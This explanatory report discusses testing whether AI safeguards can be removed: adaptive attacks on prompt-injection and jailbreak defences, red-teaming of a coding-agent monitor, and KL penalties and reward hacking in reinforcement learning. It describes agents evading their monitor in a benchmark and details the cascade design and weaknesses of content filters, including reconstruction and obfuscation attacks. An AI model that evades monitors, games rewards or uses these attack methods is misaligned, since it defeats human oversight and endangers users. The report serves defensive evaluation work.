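A fixed set of test requests makes a new method look better than it is, especially compared with the safeguard it would replace. Suppose half of the 1,000 test requests come from online forums where people share wordings that get past filters for chemical names. The old filter will do badly on that half because people chose those wordings to beat filters like it. Nobody has yet had the chance to find wordings that beat the new training. If the company switches off the filter, people on the forums will start sharing requests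 that get past the training, and the training's miss rate will rise.

Researchers learned this lesson from image classifiers, programs that label the contents of pictures. Tiny changes to a picture can make a classifier mislabel it, and many teams have published defences against such changes. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, defeated seven of the nine defences that a leading conference had accepted that year. According to Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, the share of developers who tried adaptive attacks on their own defences rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues still substantially weakened all 13 defences they examined, even though the developers of almost all of them had tried adaptive attacks. Developers had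 often reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without adapting it to their own.

### Twelve published defences

Tests of language models have had the same weakness. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* (USENIX Security). Some were meant to stop prompt injection, and others to stop jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to make a model break its developer's rules. Developers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, usually in tests that used fixed lists of known attacks or general-purpose attack programs not adapted to the defence.

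Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attacker: programs that exploit a model's internal calculations, AI models trained to attack through reinforcement learning, search programs that keep rewriting their most promising attempts, and people. For each defence, they chose the attackers they thought most likely to succeed. More than 500 people took part in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes. People and programs could both see how the system responded and try again.

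| Type of defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Extra instructions or markers remind the model which text to trust | Above 95% against all three |
| Training | The model learns from examples of attacks | 96% to 100% against all three |
| Filtering | A separate model looks for attacks | 90% or more against three, 71% against the fourth |
| Secret knowledge | The system runs a hidden check that attackers supposedly know nothing about | 95% against one, success in every case against the other |

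The defences were tested on different benchmarks, so the table cannot be used to rank them. The attacked models also date from 2025 or earlier, and one of the newer ones, GPT-5 Mini, was harder to beat. The search program succeeded against it in 47% to 81% of cases, depending on the defence. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well current models resist attack, but strong evidence that fixed attacks can miss weaknesses. On one benchmark's fixed attacks, GPT-5 Mini had a perfect score with no added defence, yet the search program then beat it in 75% of cases. A developer who used only the fixed attacks would have seen no benefit from adding a defence.

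### Failures that appear after the first attempt

A test can also stop too soon. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark presented at the ICML conference, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) had one AI model attack another in 21 simulated jobs, such as reviewing expenses or extracting tasks from a meeting transcript. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and saw the defender's answer after each one. The defender kept no memory between rounds, as if each were a new session. Three models played both roles in every combination, which gave 945 contests.

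| Rounds allowed | Claude Opus 4.6 beaten | GPT-5.4 beaten | Gemini 2.5 Pro beaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

The rates were still rising when the contests ended, so even the last row is not an upper limit. Part of the rise comes from the benchmark's design, because Jain and colleagues revised the jobs to let successful attacks emerge over several rounds. In other jobs, attacks might succeed more often in the first round or improve less in later ones.

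Attackers given more attempts would win somewhat more often even if they learned nothing from their failures. To separate these effects, Jain and colleagues ran three of the jobs with attackers that couldn't see their earlier attempts or the defender's answers. These attackers won none of 36 contests. Attackers that also had 15 attempts but could see a full record of them won 13 of 36, so almost all of the danger came from learning about the particular defender.

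Attacks developed against one model often fail against another. Jain and colleagues saved 62 successful sequences of attacks and replayed them. The sequences worked in 67% of trials against the model the attacker had faced, but in only 12% of trials against the other two. A developer who tests a new method on attacks that beat some other system should therefore expect most of them to fail, even if the new method is no stronger. This may explain some of the 720 failed attempts in Anthropic's test, which used attacks tuned to an older model.

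### What an adaptive test needs

The attackers should know how the new method works and that the old safeguard is gone. Designs leak, and companies often publish them, as Anthropic did with auto mode. Nasr and colleagues tested one defence that relied on a hidden check. Their search program got past the defence in 76% of cases without information about the check, and in 95% with full details of the design.

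A result also means little without the attackers' budget in attempts, time or money. It is best to report the success rate at several points as the budget is used, because a single figure could come from the first or last row of the table above. The budget should match what a real attacker would spend. Someone trying to steal a password may give up after an evening, but a team testing a filter meant to block instructions for mass killing should assume a patient, well-funded attacker.

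People and programs find different weaknesses, so a test needs both. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 cases that both attempted, while the search program succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favors the people, because hundreds of them could try each case and the program had one run. Of the three participants who attempted all 29 cases, only one beat the program. Programs have probably also improved since 2025.

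The choice of attacking program also affects the result. Jain and colleagues measured a success rate against Claude Opus 4.6 of 14.3% when another copy of Opus attacked and 2.9% when GPT-5.4 did. Using GPT-5.4 alone would have made the defending Opus look five times safer. All three attackers together found about twice as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone, but they also had three times as many contests, which may explain some of the difference.

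The team has to define success before the attacks begin. Jain and colleagues counted 108 successes in their 945 contests under their main rule and 152 under a broader one. Automatic graders are another problem, because an attacking program can learn to get high scores from the grader without achieving anything harmful. Nasr and colleagues saw this happen and checked their successful attacks by hand.

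Developers should attack their own method first, since they know best where it might be weak, but outsiders should attack it afterwards. Most developers of the 13 image defences believed they had done adaptive tests, and outsiders still got past the defences. Outside testers have less reason to stop early if they are paid whatever the result and are free to publish it.

A method scores better on attacks that its developer used to improve it than it would on new ones, so outside testers should keep a set of attacks that the developer never sees. Scores on that set will also become inflated if the developer keeps adjusting the method until they improve.

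Finally, the team needs a stopping rule. Suppose a flawed method has a 20% chance of surviving a round of attacks, and after each failure the developer makes a small repair that leaves the main flaw in place. The chance that it survives at least one of five rounds is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

A team that stops testing after the first round with no successful attacks will probably approve the new method. It is better to decide in advance how much effort the attackers will spend and which results would mean keeping the old safeguard. For example, the team might accept a result only if the attackers have used their whole budget and the last quarter of it produced no new kind of successful attack. Any repair to the method would restart the budget, with new held-out attacks.

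Even then, a clean result doesn't put a limit on the failure rate. The rule of three assumes that test cases are a random sample of the cases the system will meet, but attackers choose their cases. Nasr and colleagues write that a test can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

### Apollo Research and auto mode

Before auto mode became the default, Anthropic had Apollo Research attack its classifier in a two-week pilot that followed several of these rules. According to Apollo's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026), the testers inserted failures of varying severity into records of real coding sessions, and used fixed benchmarks and more dynamic attacks.

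Apollo gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks, with recommendations. Anthropic then improved the classifier, mainly by telling it more about what it was protecting, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo retested it on a set of attacks that Anthropic never saw. The classifier now caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Anthropic reports that the miss rate across both sets fell from 12% to 7%.

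The combined fall would be weak evidence by itself, because Anthropic had studied some of the attacks. Anthropic did not publish a separate miss rate for the held-out set, but a rough estimate is possible. If that set also started at 12%, the new rate would be half of 12%, plus 2% of the 88% that the classifier used to catch:

6% + 1.8% = 7.8%

This is close to the combined 7%, so the improvement probably wasn't limited to attacks that Anthropic had seen.

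Apollo's retest used the same held-out attacks on both versions of the classifier, so it included no attacks designed against the improved version. An attacker who studied that version might find new weaknesses, perhaps in the extra information it now receives. Apollo warns that giving a monitor too much information increases the risk of prompt injection. Apollo plans to repeat such campaigns when developers release new versions of their monitors or when the monitored models become riskier.

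The pilot also had no human-approval condition, so it cannot show how many of the remaining 7% a person would have stopped. Anthropic adds that the attacks were more malicious than anything its agent would do unprompted, and that the 7% should not be read as a miss rate in real use.

When a classifier watches an agent, the adaptive attacker may be the agent itself. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* describes EvasionBench, a September 2026 benchmark that gave agents 50 tasks, each requiring an operation their monitor had forbidden. The agents knew about the monitor, and nobody told them to get around it. Given three tries, agents attempted to evade the monitor in up to 98% of tasks and succeeded in up to 88%. Testing a classifier on single actions would miss this, because a blocked agent can try something else.

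### How a score of zero and a working attack can both be right

The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports that security researcher Johann Rehberger built an attack tailored to auto mode within two weeks of it becoming the default. In a few runs, the attack succeeded 60% to 80% of the time. Anthropic replied, in Rehberger's paraphrase, that auto mode is there for convenience and that its classifier offers best-effort protection but does not guarantee security.

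Rehberger ran three versions of the attack five times each, and Crosley reports 10 successes in the 15 runs. If the runs are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 38% to 88%. Even the lower end is far above the 0% success rate that outside testers had measured in 720 attempts.

The zero result is an average over many attacks that other people had written for an older model, while Rehberger's rate describes a few attacks that he had developed against the system he was testing. Even if one in every 1,000 attacks that the outside testers might have written would get through, there would be about a 93% chance that all 72 of their scenarios failed. But a researcher looking for such an attack needs to find it only once and can then reuse it.

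His attack was also not a classic prompt injection, because the agent never followed instructions from the attacker. A reader pointed this out, and Willison (2026) agrees. The outside test covered prompt injection, so a perfect score on it was a poor guide to other types of attack.

Neither result shows whether removing human approval made users less safe. Crosley notes that every step the agent took looked reasonable by itself, so many users would probably have approved them all. But Willison reports that in a few runs the agent noticed the harmful program and tried to stop it, and auto mode blocked the agent from doing so. A person might have allowed it. Someone would have to run the same attack on users who still have approval prompts to find out.

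By Crosley's account, Anthropic replied that it regards isolation from the rest of the computer and limits on network access as the real barrier to determined attackers. If so, a safety case for dropping the prompts should either require those protections or exclude from its scope people whose agents read material from strangers. Early in September, Anthropic reduced what auto mode approves without asking, but it did not claim in the release notes that this would have stopped Rehberger's attack.

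### How much easier removal makes an attack

Some designs rule out whole classes of attack, which weakens the objection that any defence falls to enough effort and that developers who must pass adaptive tests could therefore never remove a safeguard. Nasr and colleagues left agents that fix their plan before reading any untrusted text out of their tests, because planted instructions could not have changed the plan in most of the test cases. However, such agents can do only a limited range of tasks, and most safeguards have no comparable guarantee.

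The objection is largely right for those safeguards, but the team can still decide fairly whether to remove them. It needs to know how much easier an attack becomes without the old safeguard. Suppose a request for a poison recipe succeeds 0.1% of the time with both safeguards and 1% of the time with the new training alone. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

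| Attempts | Both safeguards | New training alone | Increase, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.9 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 9.6% | 8.6 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63.4% | 53.9 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | over 99.9% | 36.8 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | about 0 |

With a margin of one point, the filter looks unnecessary after one attempt and again after 10,000. In between, removing it makes an attack much more likely to succeed, because an attacker needs only 100 attempts on average to beat the training alone, compared with 1,000 to beat both safeguards. A margin for an adaptive test therefore has to specify the number of attempts, or limit how far the average number needed to succeed may fall. Real attackers learn from each attempt, so their chances would rise faster than the table shows.

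Some of Nasr and colleagues' results allow a comparison of cost, though the study was not designed to measure it. The figures below are for an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, MELON runs a hidden check, and PIGuard is a filter.

| Added defence | Fixed attacks that succeeded | Cases the search program won | Median attempts when it won | Ordinary tasks completed |
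|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

Without Spotlighting, an attacker would need about one fewer attempt to beat this agent. MELON and PIGuard both have perfect results against the fixed attacks, but PIGuard is considerably harder to beat. Although most accounts of the study would count PIGuard as broken, removing it would let the search program succeed in every case, usually in far fewer attempts. Removing it would also let the agent complete nearly twice as many ordinary tasks, which is a real argument for doing so.

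Making 46 attempts is trivial for a program that can run all night, but hard for someone whose account closes after three blocked requests. Nasr and colleagues consider filters useful, within limits, because they stop unsophisticated attackers. Removing a filter could therefore increase harm even if experts could always get past it.

To measure how much removing the old filter changes the effort an attack takes, attackers have to work separately against the system with the filter and the system without it. If they develop their attacks only against the system without the filter and then replay them on the system with it, the filter will look more effective than it is, because nobody has tried to avoid it.

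Jain and colleagues made a comparison of this kind for a very simple safeguard, a paragraph telling the defender to distrust later additions that contradict earlier material. The attacker could adapt whether or not the paragraph was there. Attackers won 110 of 270 contests without the paragraph and 70 of 270 with it. In two of the six jobs, both involving false claims of authority, their wins fell from 13 and 10 to zero. In a job where the defender had to protect another user's password, attackers won 18 of 45 contests either way.

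A team would need many more contests before it could rule out that dropping the paragraph from the password job causes an important loss. With only 45 contests per version, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 20 points worse to 20 points better.

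## Dropping the KL penalty in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning finds weaknesses in a reward much as an attacker finds weaknesses in a filter. The KL penalty limits this search by penalizing large departures from the reference model. Whether teams could drop the penalty depended on the reward, the length of the run and the other limits on the model's updates.

### How the penalty works

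With the penalty, training tries to maximize

expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π is the model in training and π_ref is the reference model. The expected reward is the average score of the model's answers. The developer chooses β (beta), which sets the price of moving away from the reference model. For a single question, the KL divergence is a sum over every possible answer y:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) × ln(π(y) / π_ref(y))

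The KL divergence is zero when both models give every answer with the same probability, and it grows as the trained model favours answers that the reference model would rarely give. Real models have far too many possible answers to compute the full sum, so training software estimates it from a sample.

Suppose a maths question has only three possible answers: the right one, a wrong one, and a wrong one with strange formatting that causes a grading error. The reference model gives these answers 60%, 39% and 1% of the time, and the grader awards them 1, 0 and 2 points. A model that always uses the formatting trick scores 2 points, and its KL divergence from the reference model is ln(1/0.01), or 4.61. A model that gives the three answers 83%, 7% and 10% of the time averages only 1.03 points, but its KL divergence is 0.38.

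When β is 0.5, the mostly honest model has a total of 0.84, compared with −0.30 for the model that always cheats. Lowering β to 0.1 reverses their ranking, with 0.99 for the mostly honest model and 1.54 for the one that always cheats.

A known formula, which Ackermann and colleagues restate, gives the best possible model for any β:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(reward(y) / β)

The table applies it to the example.

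| β | Average reward | Right answers | Trick answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.62 | 60% | 1% |
| 1 | 0.85 | 78% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 1.03 | 83% | 10% |
| 0.25 | 1.47 | 52% | 47% |
| 0.1 | 2.00 | 0.3% | 99.7% |

As the penalty weight β falls, the reward keeps rising, while the share of right answers rises and then collapses. Real training runs show a similar pattern. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained a small chat model without the penalty and scored it with a second reward model not used in training. The second model's score peaked after rising 1.27 points, by which time the training reward had risen 2.80. The second model's score could then fall as the chat model drifted further from its starting point.

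### What the penalty does

The penalty does at least three jobs.

It limits reward hacking, because a learned reward is most reliable for answers like those it learned from, which usually came from the reference model or something close to it. Wang and colleagues give a bound that makes this precise. For any positive number λ,

average error in the reward ≤ (KL + c) / λ

where c depends on λ and on how wrong the reward is about the reference model's own answers. A small KL divergence therefore keeps the average error small, provided the reward was fairly accurate to begin with.

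The penalty for moving away from the reference model also steadies training by helping to keep the model's answers varied. In GRPO, the most common method, the model writes several answers to each question, and training favours those that score above the group's average. If the answers become nearly identical, which researchers call entropy collapse, there is little left to compare and learning stalls.

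Finally, the penalty preserves earlier behaviour by discouraging changes that don't affect the reward. But training software computes it only on the questions in the training run. In a run on maths problems, the penalty discourages the model from changing how it answers them, but gives at most indirect protection to the model's refusal to explain how to make poisons.

### The case for dropping it

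Removing the KL penalty is easiest to defend when a fixed rule supplies the reward, as in *DAPO*. Its rule gives 1 point for a correct final answer and −1 for anything else. To make answers easy to check, the team rewrote its questions so that every answer is a whole number. For example, if the original answer has the form (a + √b)/c, the new question asks for a + b + c. Strange formatting cannot make a wrong number correct, so the trick in the example above would not earn the point.

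The team's stated argument, that a reasoning model may move far from its starting point anyway, is weaker because it shows that the penalty has a drawback without ruling out a benefit. In the published results, the score on a maths competition rose from 30 to 50 as the team added five techniques one after another, but none of these steps isolates the effect of the KL penalty.

*DAPO* kept another limit, clipping, which removes the incentive to change the probability of a token (a word or part of a word) by more than a set proportion before the model generates new answers. The limits are a 20% decrease and a 28% increase. Clipping slows the model's drift but doesn't limit the total drift. If a token's probability started at 1% and rose by 28% with every batch of answers, it would reach 85% after 18 batches.

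Wang and colleagues object to the penalty for a different reason. They call it a "last-resort hedge" because it limits the damage a bad reward can do without correcting the reward. The example supports their objection, since the model gives the trick answer 10% of the time even with the best β in the table. They propose correcting the reward instead, by adding a bonus for high-scoring answers that the model still rarely gives. The bonus discourages the model from always giving one answer that the reward may overrate. With it, the independent score peaked at 1.43 points above its starting value, compared with 1.27 for ordinary GRPO.

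None of the nine methods in the paper's main comparison used a KL penalty, so the result cannot show that the bonus replaces one. The paper also notes that every method tested could deteriorate after drifting too far, which the penalty is meant to prevent. The paper's own method drops the penalty but still measures the KL divergence during training, and hedges more as the divergence grows.

### A long run that kept the penalty

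Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up RL*, kept the penalty in a much longer run at NVIDIA. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 16,000 GPU hours on maths, code, science, puzzles and instruction following. They reply that *DAPO*'s argument for dropping the penalty often applies to raw models with no prior fine-tuning. Their own model could already reason coherently before the run, so it needed to change less and had more existing ability that training could damage.

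They also compared runs with and without the penalty. Without it, the variety of the model's answers dropped sharply early in training. A penalty with a β of just 0.0001 reduced the problem, and so did *DAPO*'s looser upper limit on clipping alone. The final run used both, but the comparison they describe has no run with both, so it remains unclear how much the penalty added once the new clipping was in place. Supporters of the penalty can therefore leave the same gap in their evidence as its critics.

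A β of 0.0001 is also very small. In the maths example, the penalty for always using the trick would be less than 0.0005 points, while the trick earns 2. Penalty sizes can't be compared exactly across training runs because rewards and answer lengths differ, but a penalty this weak probably did little to stop reward hacking. Its benefit in this run is therefore evidence about its effect on stability and variety.

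Training sometimes went wrong even with the penalty. When the team extended its first stage, scores on a coding test dropped suddenly. The team fixed this by resetting the reference model to a recent copy of the model in training and restarting the optimizer, which applies the training updates. Because it did both at once, it is unclear which of them helped.

Resetting the reference also weakens the penalty. Ackermann and colleagues show that, in theory, training k times in a row with penalty β, resetting the reference each time, produces the same model as training once with penalty β/k. In the maths example, five rounds at β = 0.5 would be equivalent to one round at β = 0.1, where the model almost always cheats.

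This worked better in practice than the theory suggested. On a summarization task, five rounds gave about the same training reward as the equivalent weaker penalty, but a significantly higher score from an independent reward model. The researchers attribute the difference to the path that training takes, and this explanation led them to gradient regularization.

### Gradient regularization as a replacement

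The method assumes that reward hacks often sit on sharp peaks in the reward. If adding some brackets to a wrong answer raises its reward from 0 to 2, two nearly identical answers have very different rewards. They are unlikely to differ that much in quality, so at least one of the rewards is probably wrong. Training that avoids sharp peaks should therefore avoid many such errors.

The gradient measures how steeply the reward changes as training adjusts the model's parameters. Gradient regularization subtracts a penalty for steepness:

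expected reward − γ × (length of the gradient)²

The developer chooses γ (gamma), which plays the same role as β in the KL penalty. The penalty uses the square of the slope, so it discourages sharp peaks. For example, if two peaks of equal height fall away as 50x² and 0.5x², where x is the distance from the top, their slopes at a distance of 0.1 are 10 and 0.1. The penalty there is 10,000 times as large on the sharper peak.

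Each training step works as follows:

1. The model answers a batch of questions, and the reward scores the answers.
2. The software computes the gradient.
3. It moves the parameters a tiny distance along the gradient and computes a second gradient there, reusing the same answers.
4. It uses the difference between the two gradients to estimate how quickly the slope is changing.
5. It restores the original parameters and updates them with the first gradient plus a correction based on that difference.

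The extra work adds little to the total time. In one set of experiments, it lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the answers took 7.4 seconds.

Ackermann and colleagues tested the method on school maths problems with two kinds of reward. One was a fixed rule that checked the final answer. The other was a score from a judge, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that could see the correct answer. Both rewards also gave some points for formatting. The table shows accuracy on test questions for models with 0.5 billion (0.5B) and 1.5 billion (1.5B) parameters.

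| Training | Rule, 0.5B | Rule, 1.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No regularization | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

With the rule, the KL penalty made almost no difference to the larger model and lowered the smaller model's score by about 8 points. With the judge, the larger model fell to 1.9% without regularization, far below its score before training, while the penalty kept it at 55.5%. The task and the model were the same, so the need for the safeguard depended on the reward. If a team had tested removal with the rule and then switched to the judge, its model would have lost nearly all of its ability to solve these problems.

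In the runs with the judge and without regularization, models learned to earn high scores by writing excessive brackets and made-up tags. The gradient grew as this behavior began, which supports the idea about sharp peaks.

Gradient regularization also did better than the KL penalty when the reward came from a model of human preferences. An AI grader compared each trained model's answers with reference answers. The largest model, with 3 billion parameters, won 59.2% of these comparisons when trained with gradient regularization and 52.8% when trained with the penalty. For the 1.5B model, the team repeated the whole procedure three times, including training the reward model, and gradient regularization beat a fixed penalty each time, by 1.6 to 3.2 points. However, a penalty with resets did best where the reward model was most accurate.

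These results support the claim that the new method works better than the penalty, at least in small models. The maths comparison may exaggerate the difference, because the team did not tune the strength of either method and trained the gradient-regularized models with larger steps, after trying two step sizes for them. A better-tuned penalty might have closed some of the gap. In the preference experiments, the team did tune the strength of each method.

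The results do not show that the penalty is unnecessary, because neither the main comparisons nor the appendix includes a run that combines the new method with the penalty. Limited compute is unlikely to explain the omission, since the 1.5B preference runs reached their stopping points in under 45 minutes on eight GPUs. The team also did not test whether its models kept abilities unrelated to the training task.

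The KL penalty might still be useful because, as Ackermann and colleagues warn, a reward can have a peak that is flat but wrong. Gradient regularization could then steer the model towards the error, and the small gradient would look reassuring. The researchers didn't see this happen, but a grader that rewards flattery could have such a flaw, because many different flattering answers would score well. The user ratings that helped weaken the restraint on sycophancy in GPT-4o may have been a reward of this kind.

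The KL penalty does not depend on whether a peak is sharp or flat. It penalizes a flattering answer as much as an oddly formatted one if the reference model is equally unlikely to give either. The two methods may therefore miss different errors.

### When the penalty was not enough

Two studies tested the KL penalty in training that had become unstable. In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7B maths model with *DAPO* until its score on a competition test peaked, then continued training from there with penalties of different strengths. In *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) used puzzles in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target.

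| Set-up | No penalty | Weaker penalty | Strong penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, continued from the best point | Test scores fell | Test scores fell later (β from 0.001 to 0.1) | Test scores held but stopped improving (β = 1) |
| Puzzles, training without clipping | Collapsed | Collapsed | Stable |
| Puzzles, one update per batch | Collapsed | Collapsed (β = 0.001) | Not tested |

The maths result weakens the argument that checking answers by rule makes a safeguard unnecessary. Although the reward was accurate, it kept rising while test scores fell, because the model was learning habits that worked only on the training questions. Some limit on this was needed, but the KL penalty provided one only by blocking further learning.

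Huang and colleagues attribute the failure to an asymmetry in the KL divergence. It penalizes the trained model for giving answers that the reference model would rarely give, but penalizes it little for abandoning good ones. Suppose the reference model uses two methods of solving a problem equally often, and the trained model gives up one of them completely. The KL divergence is then only ln 2, or 0.69, which reduces the reward by 0.07 points when β is 0.1. The divergence would be infinite if it were calculated in the other direction, from the reference model to the trained one. The penalty may therefore be worse at preserving earlier behaviour than its usual description implies.

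The replacement for the KL penalty adds a correct answer from the reference model to each group of answers during training, so training still includes methods the model might otherwise stop using.

The puzzle experiments show how the need for the penalty depends on clipping. Clipping compares the model with the version that generated the current batch of answers. With only one update per batch, the two versions are identical when compared, so clipping never takes effect. A developer who reduces the number of updates to one can therefore disable this safeguard without changing its settings. Zhang and colleagues found that training was stable with two updates per batch but collapsed with one. A penalty of 0.001 did not prevent the collapse, and the reward fell to zero around step 900. They tried no other strength in that experiment, so a stronger penalty might have worked.

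Training was kept stable by skipping answers that the model already considered very likely, with an average probability above about 86% per token. But this was tested only on models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, so it is not known whether it would work in much larger ones.

The late collapse also means that Ackermann and colleagues' results on gradient regularization are not good evidence about runs many times as long as theirs. They made one update per batch, so clipping had no effect, and most of their preference runs lasted 500 or 1,000 steps, with early stopping.

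### Testing removal in a new training run

A team that wants to drop the penalty has to test the change under the conditions of its own run, with the same reward, the same number of updates per batch and at least the planned number of steps. It should compare four setups (the penalty alone, the new method alone, both and neither) and put equal effort into tuning each. Otherwise, the new method may win only because the penalty was too weak or too strong.

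Each job of the penalty needs its own measurement.

| Job | What to measure | Sign that the penalty is still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting reward hacking | Quality of answers, judged by a method that training never uses | Reward rises as much without the penalty, but quality rises less |
| Steadying training | Reward and variety of answers throughout the run | More runs collapse without it |
| Preserving earlier behaviour | Refusals and unrelated skills, before and after training | Larger losses without it |

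The team should decide in advance when each run will stop. If it instead uses the independent measure of quality to pick the best point in each run, a method that later collapses can look as good as one that stays stable. During the real run, the team may not have that measure to help it decide when to stop.

Each condition also needs several runs. If s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the scores in two conditions, the number of runs each needs to estimate the difference to within m points is roughly

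n = 1.96² × (s₁² + s₂²) / m²

For the 0.5B models, the standard deviations with the rule were 1.2 points for the KL penalty and 1.0 for gradient regularization. With the judge, they were 1.7 and 2.8. Estimating the difference between the two methods to within one point would take about 10 runs per condition with the rule and 42 with the judge. These run counts are rough because each standard deviation comes from three runs. A team training a large model can't do that many runs, so it would have to do most of the testing on smaller models and accept a wider margin of error for the large one.

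The team should also plant known errors in the reward. One run could give extra points for an odd string of brackets, which would create a sharp peak in the reward, and another could give them for flattery, which would probably create a broad one. If the new method prevents the brackets but not the flattery, and adding the KL penalty reduces the flattery, the penalty is still preventing harm that the new method doesn't.

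If the run passes these tests with a rule-checked reward, the team can drop the penalty for that kind of run. The team would have to test again before adding a learned reward or a model as judge, even for a small part of the score. Measuring the KL divergence is still useful without the penalty, because a sudden rise can give the team a reason to check the model's answers before any problem appears in the reward.

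## Replacing a content filter

A team can temporarily switch off a content filter and compare the results without a new training run, so evidence for removing a filter should be easier to collect than evidence for dropping the KL penalty. But in the best-documented replacement of a filter, nobody tested the unfiltered model against attacks.

### Where filters sit

A content filter can remove dangerous documents from the training data, block a request before it reaches the model, or check an answer before the user sees it. Refusal training, which teaches a model to turn down harmful requests, relies instead on the model's judgement of what the user wants. According to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), refusal training works against openly malicious requests but can fail when users hide their purpose in a harmless-looking question.

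| Where the filter sits | What it can catch when refusal training fails | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Requests for knowledge the model never learned, however the user words them | Facts that the user pastes in or the model looks up |
| User's request | Harmful requests that the model would have agreed to | Requests split into harmless-looking pieces |
| Model's answer | Harmful text, whatever question produced it | Answers in a code that makes sense only next to the question |

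Some models badly need a filter. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), a model with no external filter answered 349 of 520 harmful prompts from one public list and 178 of 200 from another. However, most refusals of harmless prompts came from the filter, not the model. Because the model refused only a minority of the harmful prompts by itself, these results are weak evidence about models with thorough safety training.

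### Anthropic's first filters

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two filters that Anthropic built to stop its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The filters are language models trained on examples that other models wrote from a "constitution", a list of rules in plain language. The rules allow explanations of high-school chemistry, for instance, but not instructions for purifying restricted chemicals. One filter reads the user's request, while the other scores the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through.

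The team tested a safety-trained model with and without the classifiers, using jailbreak attempts kept out of the classifiers' training data. Anthropic reports that 86% of the attempts succeeded against the model alone and 4.4% succeeded with the classifiers added, a drop of about 82 percentage points. The test may overstate the classifiers' benefit, because people developed most jailbreak techniques to defeat refusal training, not filters. In a later public contest, one participant found a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most questions in a field.

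The filters also increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7% and raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

Attackers eventually found two weaknesses, both caused by judging the request and the answer separately. In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters pieces of a question through something harmless, such as a long computer program, and asks the model to put them together. In an obfuscation attack, the model's answer uses disguised terms, such as "food flavorings" for dangerous chemicals, so it looks innocent to a classifier that checks it without the request.

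Such tricks also make the model less capable. One cut Claude Opus 4's score on a test of graduate-level science from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another cut it to 49%. The gap between the two scores worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce the model's capability even less.

### How the new cascade works

In January 2026, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, described the replacement. Its main component is an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. Running one on all traffic cost 50% more than the old pair, so the team arranged its filters in a cascade, in which a cheap filter decides what a more expensive one will check. The final version works like this:

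1. As the model writes, a probe calculates a score from the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to each word.
2. The software averages the score over recent words, so that a single suspicious word counts for little.
3. If the average stays below a threshold, the user receives the answer and no other filter checks it. This was the outcome for about 94.5% of real traffic.
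4. If the average passes the threshold, a larger classifier reads the exchange.
5. The system combines the two scores, with a weight of 55% for the probe and 45% for the classifier, and blocks the answer if the result is too high.

The probe adds almost no computation because it uses activations the model has already computed. In one example from the researchers, a probe needs about 380,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe can also be set to flag too much, because a high score leads to a second check rather than an immediate refusal.

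A miss becomes final at step 3. If the probe fails to escalate a share m₁ of harmful exchanges, and the second stage clears a share m₂ of those it receives, then

overall miss rate = m₁ + (1 − m₁) × m₂

Suppose the probe misses 2% of harmful content and the second stage misses 5% of what the probe flags. The cascade then misses 6.9%, and even a perfect second stage could not bring that below 2%. Unlike defence in depth, a cascade lets harm through if either stage fails, so a developer should not count the stages as two layers of defence.

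The probe can also cause a miss at step 5. Suppose the system blocks any exchange with a combined score above zero. If the probe gives an exchange −2, which is still high enough to escalate it, and the classifier gives it +2, the combined score is −0.2 and the answer goes out, even though the classifier alone would have blocked it.

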